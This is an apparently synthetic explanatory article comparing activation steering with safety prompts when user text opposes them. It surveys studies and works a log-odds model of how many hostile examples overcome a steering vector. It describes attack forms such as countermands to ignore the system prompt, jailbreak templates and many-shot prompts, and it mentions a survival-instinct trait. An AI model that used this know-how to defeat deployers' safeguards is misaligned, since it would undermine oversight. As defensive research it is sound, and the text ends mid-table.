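# Activation steering versus opposing instructions in the prompt

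## What steering and prompting change inside a language model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A company that runs a chatbot might use it to make the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests or less likely to flatter people. Safety prompts are more familiar and serve the same purpose. They are written instructions that ask for the safe behaviour and usually sit ahead of the conversation. Their well-known weakness is that other people can write text that contradicts them. Some researchers hope steering avoids this weakness because it does not work through text, but others doubt that it does.

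Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most researchers can study it only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest commercial systems.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It appends the token it picks to the text and runs again. Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that a stack of layers revises. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from the stream and adds its result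 back in. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has a part that processes each token separately and a part, called attention, that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for that token and each one before it. The closer a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token's value. The weighted average of the values then goes into the current token's residual stream.

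A prompt acts entirely through attention. An instruction to answer in French doesn't change the model's weights. The model computes keys and values for the instruction's tokens, and every later token can draw on them, including those the model writes. How much each token draws on them varies a great deal. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) computed the activations for the same responses with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a prompt asking for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

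Steering edits a model's existing vectors, while prompting adds tokens for it to read, but their effects can be similar. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for a single attention head with the rest of the context fixed and under certain conditions, some shift to one existing token exactly reproduces the output that an extra prompt token would have caused. The match becomes less exact as the token attending to the context changes, and generally also as the prompt gets longer. The proof does not extend to a whole model.

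### Building a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on the other, scaled the resulting vector, and added it to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. Adding a vector for weddings increased how often GPT-2-XL produced text about weddings from about 2% of the time to over 90%.

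Later that year Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, to average out noise. Their method, contrastive activation addition or CAA, is a form of what most papers call difference of means. It goes like this:

1. Write multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
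2. Run the model on each question twice, once ending in each answer letter, and record the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer.
3. Average the recordings that show the behaviour, and separately average those that show its opposite.
4. Subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it.

The two versions of a question differ only in the letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what concerns topic and wording. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with and without the behaviour, the steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋. To steer, the deployer changes the residual stream h at the chosen layer:

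h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

How well a steering vector works depends on which text and token the activations are recorded from. Many researchers record at the last token of a text, where attention has already gathered information from everything earlier, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the source text and the token. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time across three models, compared with 19.8% for averages over finished answers that displayed the behaviour.

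### A worked example, and the difference between adding and removing

In a toy model, the residual stream has only two numbers. The stream is (3, 4) and (5, 6) on two requests that the model refuses, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) on two that it answers. The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). A state's score is its dot product with u, which measures how far the state lies along that direction. The average refused request scores 6.4 and the average answered one 1.4. We assume the model refuses whenever the score exceeds the midpoint, 3.9.

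| Request | State | Score, unsteered | α = 1 | α = 2 | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Harmful, with opposing text | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0 |

At α = 1, steering makes the toy model refuse the plainly worded request but not the opposed one. Doubling the strength makes it refuse both, but moves the plain request to 12.0, almost twice the average for refused requests, and a real model tends to produce poor text that far above the average. At either strength, the toy model also refuses the harmless request. This is called over-refusal, and it occurs in real models too. When Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added such a vector to Gemma 7B in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

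Adding a vector moves every state by the same amount, so the gap of 4 between the plain and the opposed request remains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) likewise points out that CAA in general does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine what the model will do.

Removing a component, h ← h − (h·u)u, sets every state's score to zero, wherever it started. In the toy model that would switch refusal off, which is no use for safety. Applied to the direction of an unwanted behaviour, the same edit would suppress that behaviour. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but remove a component at every layer, so that the model cannot represent the direction anywhere. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train some of their vectors with a one-sided version that removes the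 component only when it is positive. Activation capping raises a component only when it falls below a set floor.

### Layer, strength and token position

Steering usually works best at the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering typically works at one layer or a few, with no clear effect elsewhere. A plausible reason is that the model needs some layers to represent the behaviour and later layers to act on it. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies its edit at layer 40, with half the network's layers still to come.

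Strength is harder to set. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer and checks the predictions on eleven language models. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and the peak comes at a different α for different prompts, so no single strength is best for every input. Comparing values of α between papers also requires care. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the vector at the length the subtraction produces, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* rescales it to length 1, so the same α can mean pushes of very different size.

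Steering methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Panickssery and colleagues steer every token after the user's prompt, while Arditi and colleagues steer every token, including the prompt. For very long prompts, Wu and colleagues edit only the last 100 prompt tokens and the response. Zhu and Zhu found that editing a short span starting at the final prompt token, sometimes only that token, often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's general abilities. The usable steering strength depends heavily on which tokens are edited. For a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a maximum strength of 3 when steering every token and 50 when steering only the last prompt token.

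### Who controls the text and who controls the activations

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts. The system prompt comes first and holds the deployer's standing instructions, such as a persona, permitted topics or safety rules. The user's messages follow. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec gives developers' messages priority over users', but *Who is In Charge?* (2025) notes that models often fail to follow this ordering.

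How often an instruction fails when another contradicts it depends on the model. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on requests that contradicted a system instruction. The instruction held 84.6% of the time on average. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which used mostly harmless conflicts such as JSON against plain prose, the rate ranged from 10% to 96% across eight open-weight models. All eight obeyed the same constraints at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed them, so the failures come from the conflict, not the difficulty of the task.

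Steering avoids the conflict between two instructions in the prompt. On a hosted service, the user supplies only text. The deployer runs the model and chooses the vector, layer and strength, and the user can't see or delete the vector. The difference in computation gives little reason to prefer either method. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation runs to a few thousand tokens, and a vector adds less.

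Users who cannot change the steering vector can still influence its effect, though, because their text determines h, the state to which the deployer adds αv. With open weights, the deployer controls neither the system prompt nor the steering, since anyone who downloads the model can leave out both.

### Five forms of opposition

An opposing prompt is any text in the model's input that discourages the behaviour the steering is meant to produce. Five forms appear repeatedly in the experiments.

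| Form | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct countermand | Tells the model outright to break an instruction | A user asks the model to disregard its system prompt |
| Jailbreak template | Wraps a request the model would refuse in text written to make it comply | A stock preamble that fits around any harmful request |
| Hostile role or system prompt | Assigns a character or standing orders that call for the unwanted behaviour | A system prompt asking for the opposite of the steered trait |
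| Many-shot prompt | Shows dozens or hundreds of exchanges containing the unwanted behaviour | 128 questions, each with the answer a psychopath might give |
| Long conversation | Draws the model away from its usual behaviour over many turns | Hours of emotional disclosure |

Jailbreaks, many-shot prompts and long conversations influence a model in different ways. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues phrased the user's conflicting instruction as a jailbreak, two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while the models that normally follow system prompts showed no comparable drop. A many-shot prompt can change behaviour through examples, without any instruction to disobey. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour shifts slowly over the first examples, then quickly, then levels off. Long conversations can also change behaviour without an attacker. According to *The Assistant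 Axis* (2026), coding and how-to questions keep models in their default persona, whereas emotionally charged disclosures and requests that models reflect on their own workings reliably cause drift.

### Why success on neutral prompts may not carry over

Researchers often test steering on neutral questions. Ye and colleagues, for example, use generic questions unrelated to the target behaviour. Opposing text changes the starting state, as in the toy example. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed vector's effect depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

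The opposing text also stays in the context, where layers above the edit can still draw on it at every new token. Steering may do little to prevent this. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that, in its refusal experiments, steering lost little of its effect when the attention weights were frozen at their unsteered values. Steering worked mainly through the information that attention carries, and very little by changing which tokens the model attends to. If that holds for other behaviours, a steered model attends to a jailbreak about as much as an unsteered one does.

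A vector built from plain examples may also point the wrong way for a prompt unlike them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward obeying its system prompt and raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent answers. Compliance passed 65% in six of the eight conflict set-ups but stayed near zero in the other two.

In an early test on Llama 2 13B Chat, opposing system prompts left the effect of steering unchanged for one trait and greatly reduced it for another. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the steered trait. For survival instinct, a preference for its own continued operation, steering raised that probability from 0.35 to 0.63 with no system prompt and from 0.26 to 0.54 with an opposing one, a gain of 0.28 in both cases. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, steering raised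 it from 0.57 to 0.83 with no system prompt but only from 0.53 to 0.59 with an opposing one. Each figure is an average over 50 multiple-choice questions, and a system prompt of this kind is milder opposition than a jailbreak.

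## The view that steering holds because users cannot reach it

On this view, steering should keep working under prompts that override a written instruction, because users have no access to the steering vector. A user can contradict a safety prompt by writing more text, but the vector isn't in the text. The deployer's software adds it at every token the model writes, whatever the user has typed.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that steering holds because it acts on the residual stream, which they call "a component the adversary does not control through the input".

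Steering is also easier to keep secret, because a model can repeat its system prompt to the user, who then knows exactly what to argue against, but a vector contains no text to repeat. The influence of a prompt may also weaken as it passes through the layers, while a vector enters at full strength at the layer the deployer chose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* as an explanation for their results, but did not test it separately.

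### Countermanding a rule

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this view in May 2025. They train their steering vectors instead of computing them by difference of means. For each concept in their main dataset they have 72 instructions, each paired with an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that shows the behaviour. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), adjusts the vector toward two goals. With the vector added, y_c should be more likely than y. With the stream's component along the vector removed, y should be more likely than y_c. For an instruction x, the method computes:

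Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) · log p₊(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) · log p₊(y | x)

Δ₋ = (β₋ / |y|) · log p₋(y | x) − (1 / |y_c|) · log p₋(y_c | x)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities with the vector added and with the component removed. Dividing by an answer's length in tokens keeps length alone from lowering its score. Training minimises −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight β₊ grows when the unsteered model assigns y_c a much lower probability than y, so training gives the most weight to behaviours the model would rarely show without steering. "Reference-free" means the method has no penalty for drifting away from the unsteered model, unlike an earlier method it builds on. To suppress a behaviour at test time, the researchers give the vector a negative strength.

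The attack tests used 20 rules, such as answering only in Spanish, writing only in capital letters, or including at least four hashtags. The defender tried to stop the model from following a rule that the user wanted it to follow. The written defence was a system prompt telling the model to avoid the behaviour, placed either before the user's message (prepended) or after it (appended). In the attack, the user asked for the behaviour, declared the model unsafe and ordered it to ignore contrary instructions.

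Each score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of three ratings: how completely the answer avoids the behaviour, how well it addresses the request, and how fluent it is. A low rating on any one of them lowers the whole score. On Gemma-3-27B under attack, the prepended prompt scored 0.275, the appended prompt 0.135 and steering 0.734.

| Model | Steered layer | Prepended prompt, no attack | Prepended prompt, attack | Steering, no attack | Steering, attack |
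|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 1.039 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.983 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 1.124 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.960 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.769 | 0.427 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The prepended prompt does worse under attack as models get larger. Wu and colleagues think this is because larger models follow instructions better, including the instruction to ignore the system prompt. If so, the case for steering should get stronger as models improve. However, the researchers joined the system prompt directly to the user's text, so the pattern may not hold for models that developers have trained to prioritize a separate system message over the user's.

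The advantage of a vector over prompting did not depend much on training with RePS. On Gemma-3-27B under attack, a vector trained with an ordinary language-modelling objective scored 0.700, close to the 0.734 for RePS and far above either prompt. This is the expected result if steering holds because users cannot reach it, since both vectors are equally out of reach.

The results by layer fit the argument less well. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering was more robust than prompting on all four models, but on the two Gemma-2 models that is true only at the earlier layer. At the later layer, steering did worse than the prepended prompt on both, scoring 0.557 against 0.774 on the 2B model and 0.518 against 0.561 on the 9B model. At the earlier layer, steering led by only 0.034 on the 2B model. Users can't reach either layer, so lack of access can't explain why steering held so much better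 at one than at the other.

The attack also weakened steering in every case. Steering's score fell by about 24% on Gemma-3-27B and by more than 40% at the later layers of the Gemma-2 models. The attack was an order to disregard instructions, and the steering vector is not an instruction, so an emphatic request for the behaviour seems to have had some effect of its own.

Without the attack, prompting often did better than steering. Written prompts suppressed topical concepts, such as terms related to online gambling, more effectively at every model size, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for steering on Gemma-3-27B. On the 20 rules, steering beat both prompts on the Gemma-3 models, but the appended prompt scored highest on Gemma-2-9B, at 1.220. A deployer who expects few attacks could therefore lose some control by switching from a prompt to a steering vector.

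The larger limit is that these rules concern format, not safety. Hashtags are harmless, so Gemma's developers had little reason to train it to resist requests for them. Results also varied by rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering was good at suppressing emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but weaker on the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. The effect can also be narrow. When asked for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals, the steered model described its guide as "using all capital letters" but wrote it in ordinary type. The request evidently still influenced the answer, and steering changed only how the model carried it out.

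### Two hundred bad examples

Wu and colleagues also tried a many-shot attack on Gemma-3-12B, with up to 200 question-and-answer pairs that followed the forbidden rule. As the number of examples grew, steering did much better than the prepended prompt but only matched the appended one.

That tie counts against the argument from access, because the user can contradict the appended prompt with text of their own. Both defences that worked act after the examples, close to the answer, and for this attack that late position may have mattered more than whether the user could reach them. It is unclear why the appended prompt did so well here and so badly against the direct countermand, since the printed examples of both attacks contain an order to ignore the instructions that follow.

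Models given the appended prompt often repeated it in their answers. In a printed example, Gemma-3-27B restated the rule before replying. A deployer who wants to keep safety instructions private would therefore have a reason to prefer the vector, even where the two suppress equally well.

The edit applied only to the end of the prompt and to the answer, so the model processed nearly all the examples unsteered. The experiment doesn't show whether steering every token would have helped, or would have damaged the model's reading of a long prompt.

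### The same words as a prompt and as a vector

Wang and colleagues tested actual jailbreaks, also in May 2025. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many directions, only a few of them active at once. They run the model on questions that each have a safe and an unsafe answer, then build a steering vector from the directions that are active more strongly and more often on the safe answers. This is meant to leave out whatever else an ordinary CAA vector picks up.

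The SafeEdit benchmark contains 48 jailbreak attacks across nine categories of unsafe content. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail to produce unsafe output. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, to see what each defence cost. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-it, the version trained to follow instructions:

| Defence | SafeEdit defence rate | GSM8K accuracy |
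|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Hand-written safety prompt | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Automatically written safety prompt | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| CAA | 91.5% | 75.2% |
| STA | 95.8% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers (DPO) | 98.5% | 75.4% |

The researchers tried each prompt before the request, after it and at the start of the answer, and reported the results from its best position. Steering still stopped far more attacks. CAA did so with almost no loss of maths accuracy, while STA stopped a few more attacks but lost four points. The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the defence rate was 59.8% with neither prompt nor steering, 63.7% with the hand-written prompt and 70.8% with STA. Nearly three in ten attacks still succeeded against STA.

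A prompt is usually a sentence somebody wrote, while a vector comes from hundreds of examples. A vector might therefore defend better because it describes safe behaviour better, rather than because of how it reaches the model. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues turned the safety prompts themselves into vectors. They ran the model on each prompt followed by a space and on a space alone, then built a vector from the difference in activations at the space, so that it contained only the model's own response to the prompt. These vectors defended substantially better than the same prompts did as text, whether they were built with CAA or STA.

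This is the best evidence that the channel itself matters, but it does not control for strength. A deployer can scale up a vector in a way that isn't possible with a sentence. For the vector made from the automatically written prompt, raising the strength from −3 to 3 moved the defence rate from 9 points below the unaided model to 29.6 points above it, a rate of 100%. Part of the advantage may therefore come from applying the same content more strongly.

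A model can score a perfect defence rate because steering has broken it, since the benchmark counts a broken answer as a successful defence. With Wang and colleagues' ordinary safety vectors, strengths above 5 also raised the defence rate to 100%, but fluency fell sharply. Steering in the unsafe direction beyond −8 produced 100% too, because the model wrote repetitive, harmless fragments. A defence rate therefore means little without a measure of whether the model still works.

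Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the attention weights. Some jailbreaks appear to work by drawing attention away from the harmful part of a request. The model attended to the harmful question more strongly and more consistently across attacks under steering than with a safety prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that refusal steering keeps most of its effect when the attention weights are frozen. Both findings can be true if the extra attention accompanies the refusal without causing much of it. The two studies used different models and vectors, and nobody has tested these jailbreaks with the attention weights frozen.

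### Steering against an explicit opposite request

In the jailbreak tests, the model's safety training pushes the same way as the steering. In coding tests, the steering has no such training to help it. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) reports steering three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters toward one programming language or library while the user asked for its rival. The five pairs included Python and C++, and the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy. The vectors were differences of means, added to every token at one layer. The researchers chose the layer using half the prompts and tested on the rest, with another language model judging which option each answer used.

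Steering often overrode the prompt, so a user who explicitly asked for one library could receive code written with the other. Popular choices such as Python and NumPy were easier to impose than rarer ones such as CuPy or the C++ library Boost. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the strongest but most lopsided results, while Llama-3.1-8B gave more moderate ones. In a test with neutral prompts, raising the steering strength increased control until the code became repetitive or incomplete.

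These models also choose the popular options when the prompt contains no preference, so steering seems to override a user most easily when it pushes toward something the model already tends to do. If the same holds for safety, a vector would be more dependable for reinforcing refusals the model has already learned than for adding a behaviour the model seldom shows. Rahman and colleagues did not test safety behaviours, so this is a guess.

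Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own test of overriding is much more limited. To stop competitors from training cheap copies of a model on its answers, they steer suspected copiers' answers into odd styles, including dense jargon. They gave Gemma-3-12B a system prompt that forbade jargon and demanded plain everyday English, so the attacker controlled even the system prompt. This override completely removed the jargon style when it came from a written instruction, but the jargon stayed when it came from steering.

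The paper prints one answer for each condition and no score. The two answers address different problems. The plain one works out a babysitter's pay, and the jargon-filled one seems to be about saving for a wallet. The printed part of the steered answer never reaches a calculation, so it is hard to tell whether the model could still do the task. The steering was also fairly forceful, since each edit scales with the size of the activation it modifies. The example shows that steering can survive an override, but not how often it does.

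Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested an attack that leaves the steering alone. A competitor can collect the steered answers and have another model rewrite them in plain language. When they did this with Qwen2.5-14B, the answers became useful for training again. A user who can't reach the activations can still change the output. This matters when steering changes the style of an answer, but much less when it makes the model refuse, because a refusal contains no answer to rewrite.

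### Reaching the activations without reaching the vector

These experiments support the premise that an order to ignore instructions does not switch steering off, but they don't establish that users cannot undo its effect. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe the residual stream as something the attacker does not control through the input, which is wrong as stated. The attacker doesn't control the vector αv, but the attacker's text helps determine h, the state to which the deployer adds αv.

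Safety training shows that users can defeat a safeguard they cannot reach. A model's learned tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, which users of a hosted service can't edit. Yet about 30% of the SafeEdit attacks succeeded against Gemma-2-9B-it with no added defence, because the attackers found inputs on which the same weights produced a different answer. Steering could fail in the same way, and some attacks did get past it, about 4% with STA and 8.5% with CAA. The strongest defence on this model was DPO, which changes the weights, and it left the maths score almost intact. On the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has had no instruction training, both CAA and STA beat DPO.

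*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering does. Possible prompts are countable, so they can reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space of activations. Adding a steering vector moves the state off one of those points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector designed to hit a reachable state at one token almost surely misses at the next. The researchers also searched for matching prompts on three open-weight models, including prompts with many examples, and found none that came close to the steered states.

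The theorem is about copying an internal state, though, and an attacker only needs a different answer, which many internal states could produce. The proof also holds at any nonzero steering strength, so a state can be unreachable even when the steering is too weak to change the output. Mishra and colleagues use the result more modestly, to warn that breaking a model by steering does not show that a user could break it by prompting.

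*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) reports that input text alone reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly in small open-weight models, though the match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal. If text can produce much the same effect as a vector, it may plausibly also produce much of the opposite effect and cancel a vector.

The attention mechanism gives no reason to rule out a prompt counteracting steering. Zhu and Zhu show that shifting one token can stand in for adding a prompt token. The shift works by changing that token's key and value, and prompts also work through keys and values. The paper's single-head theorem shows only that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect, not the reverse, so it doesn't prove that a prompt can cancel a given steering vector. But it means steering doesn't operate in a separate system that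 text can't reach.

Steering therefore gains less from being out of users' reach than this view claims. A user can't remove the edit but can outweigh it if the effects of steering and prompts add up, as a rival view holds. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured how much a single ordinary sentence can counteract steering. They asked models to explain everyday topics while steering every generated token toward an unrelated subject, such as body positions during a question about probability. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

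In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B stopped partway, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer while the steering was still on. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, the figure rose to 14.8%. The share of responses with any restart, successful or not, rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Without steering, the model never restarted in 7,892 trials.

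Much of this seems to happen through text. The words a steered model writes become part of its context, where it can detect that they don't fit the question. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. But text doesn't account for everything. After correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

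Steering still held most of the time, since about 85% of responses showed no successful restart even with the added line. Recovery was most common in a narrow range of steering strengths, and stronger steering produced repetition instead. The test also steered models toward irrelevant topics, where the original question already directs the model back to the subject. To recover, a model steered toward refusing would have to treat the refusal as the mistake, which its safety training discourages. However, nobody had optimised the added line as an attack. Its effect also grew with model size, and the four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time without it. Tests on small models, which make up most of the evidence for this view, could therefore understate how well text can resist steering in larger ones.

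## The view that steering and prompts add up, so either can win

On this view, steering and prompts raise or lower the same quantity, and the model's behaviour depends on the total, so enough of either can override the other. Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts how many bad examples a prompt needs to override a given steering strength.

### Log-odds

The quantity in the formula is the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The same change in log-odds can be a large or small change in probability. Moving from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while moving from 4 to 6 adds less than two.

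Log-odds are convenient because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, into a sum. Let c stand for a persona, such as a psychopath, and c′ for its absence. After a prompt x:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is how likely the persona was before the prompt. The second is how much better the prompt fits the persona being present than absent. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the first term and that examples in the prompt change the second. They also assume that the model gives the persona's answer with probability p(c | x).

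### Deriving the formula

Suppose a prompt contains N questions, each with the answer the persona would give. If every example counted equally, the evidence for the persona would grow in proportion to N. Language models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues discount the later ones. In effect, the nth example contributes A/n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up N such contributions gives approximately γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1 − α). (Here α is the rate at which examples lose force. The formula uses m for steering strength.)

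For steering, the researchers assume that the model represents the persona along one direction, and that the log-odds rise in a straight line as the residual stream moves along it. If the log-odds equal w·h plus a constant, then replacing h with h + mv changes them by m(w·v), whatever h was. Writing a for w·v, steering adds a·m. Let b be the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The total is then:

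log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona becomes more likely than not when the total passes 0. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The vector in this formula points toward the unwanted persona, so steering for safety means a negative m.

### A worked example

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 2m − 4 + √N, and the crossover point is (4 − 2m)². The persona's answer reaches 50% probability at 16 examples without steering, 36 at m = −1 and 64 at m = −2. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

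| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

Steering raises the number of examples needed to switch the model's answer, but enough examples still switch it. A deployer who tested m = −2 on prompts without examples would see the unwanted answer about three times in 10,000 and might think the problem was solved. The same vector would fail half the time on prompts with 64 examples and most of the time on prompts with 100.

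The deployer could respond with stronger steering, but too much makes the model's output break down. If the limit in this example were m = −3, no usable strength would outweigh more than 100 examples, whereas the user could keep adding examples until the context window was full. Either side can win in principle, but the advantage goes to whichever can increase its influence further, which is probably the user when context windows are long. A deployer could reduce that advantage by limiting the length of prompts.

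The delay also depends on how quickly the model learns a pattern. With γ = 2 instead of 1, the crossover points fall from 16, 36 and 64 to 4, 9 and 16. An attacker gets much the same benefit from finding more persuasive examples as from supplying more of them.

The formula suggests that putting examples of good behaviour in the prompt is another defence. In the derivation, an example that contradicts the persona cancels one that fits it. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that fitted the persona, so this part of the theory is untested.

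### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about whether the model would say a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so that a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for the persona.

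Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with CAA vectors at one layer per model. For each number of examples, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. In each fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results for them.

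On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also did well on a task where examples teach the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96), and somewhat less well on traits the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

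These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they probably make the task look harder than it was. The strengths left out of the fit mostly lay between strengths used in it, so the formula was usually interpolating. Much of the data also came from long prompts on which the persona's answer was already close to certain. The crossover points are a better test because they fall where behaviour changes fastest.

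With many examples in the prompt, Llama gave the persona's answer almost every time at every strength in the range where steering worked normally, which was −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. This result matters most for safety, and it doesn't depend on the fit. Much stronger steering moved the probability of that answer toward 50%, even with very long prompts. On a yes-or-no question that is no better than guessing, so a deployer who steered that hard would have a model that no longer worked and still gave the persona's answer about half the time.

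Larger models may need fewer examples to take on a persona. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, and the formula fitted its behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or their vector was the cause.

The formula describes averages over many prompts and is of little use for predicting the response to any one of them. It also treats a persona as either present or absent, and Bigelow and colleagues tested it only with CAA vectors. They measured the probability of a one-word answer, and they opposed the steering only with examples, not with instructions, arguments or role-play. It isn't obvious how a cleverly written jailbreak would change N, the number of examples.

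### Instructions as opposition

The early test on Llama 2 13B Chat by Panickssery and colleagues gives a rough check on whether steering also adds to an opposing instruction. If it does, steering should raise the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the system prompt opposes it. Converting their averages into log-odds gives the following:

| Trait | Gain from steering, no system prompt | Gain from steering, opposing system prompt |
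|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Corrigibility | 1.30 | 0.24 |

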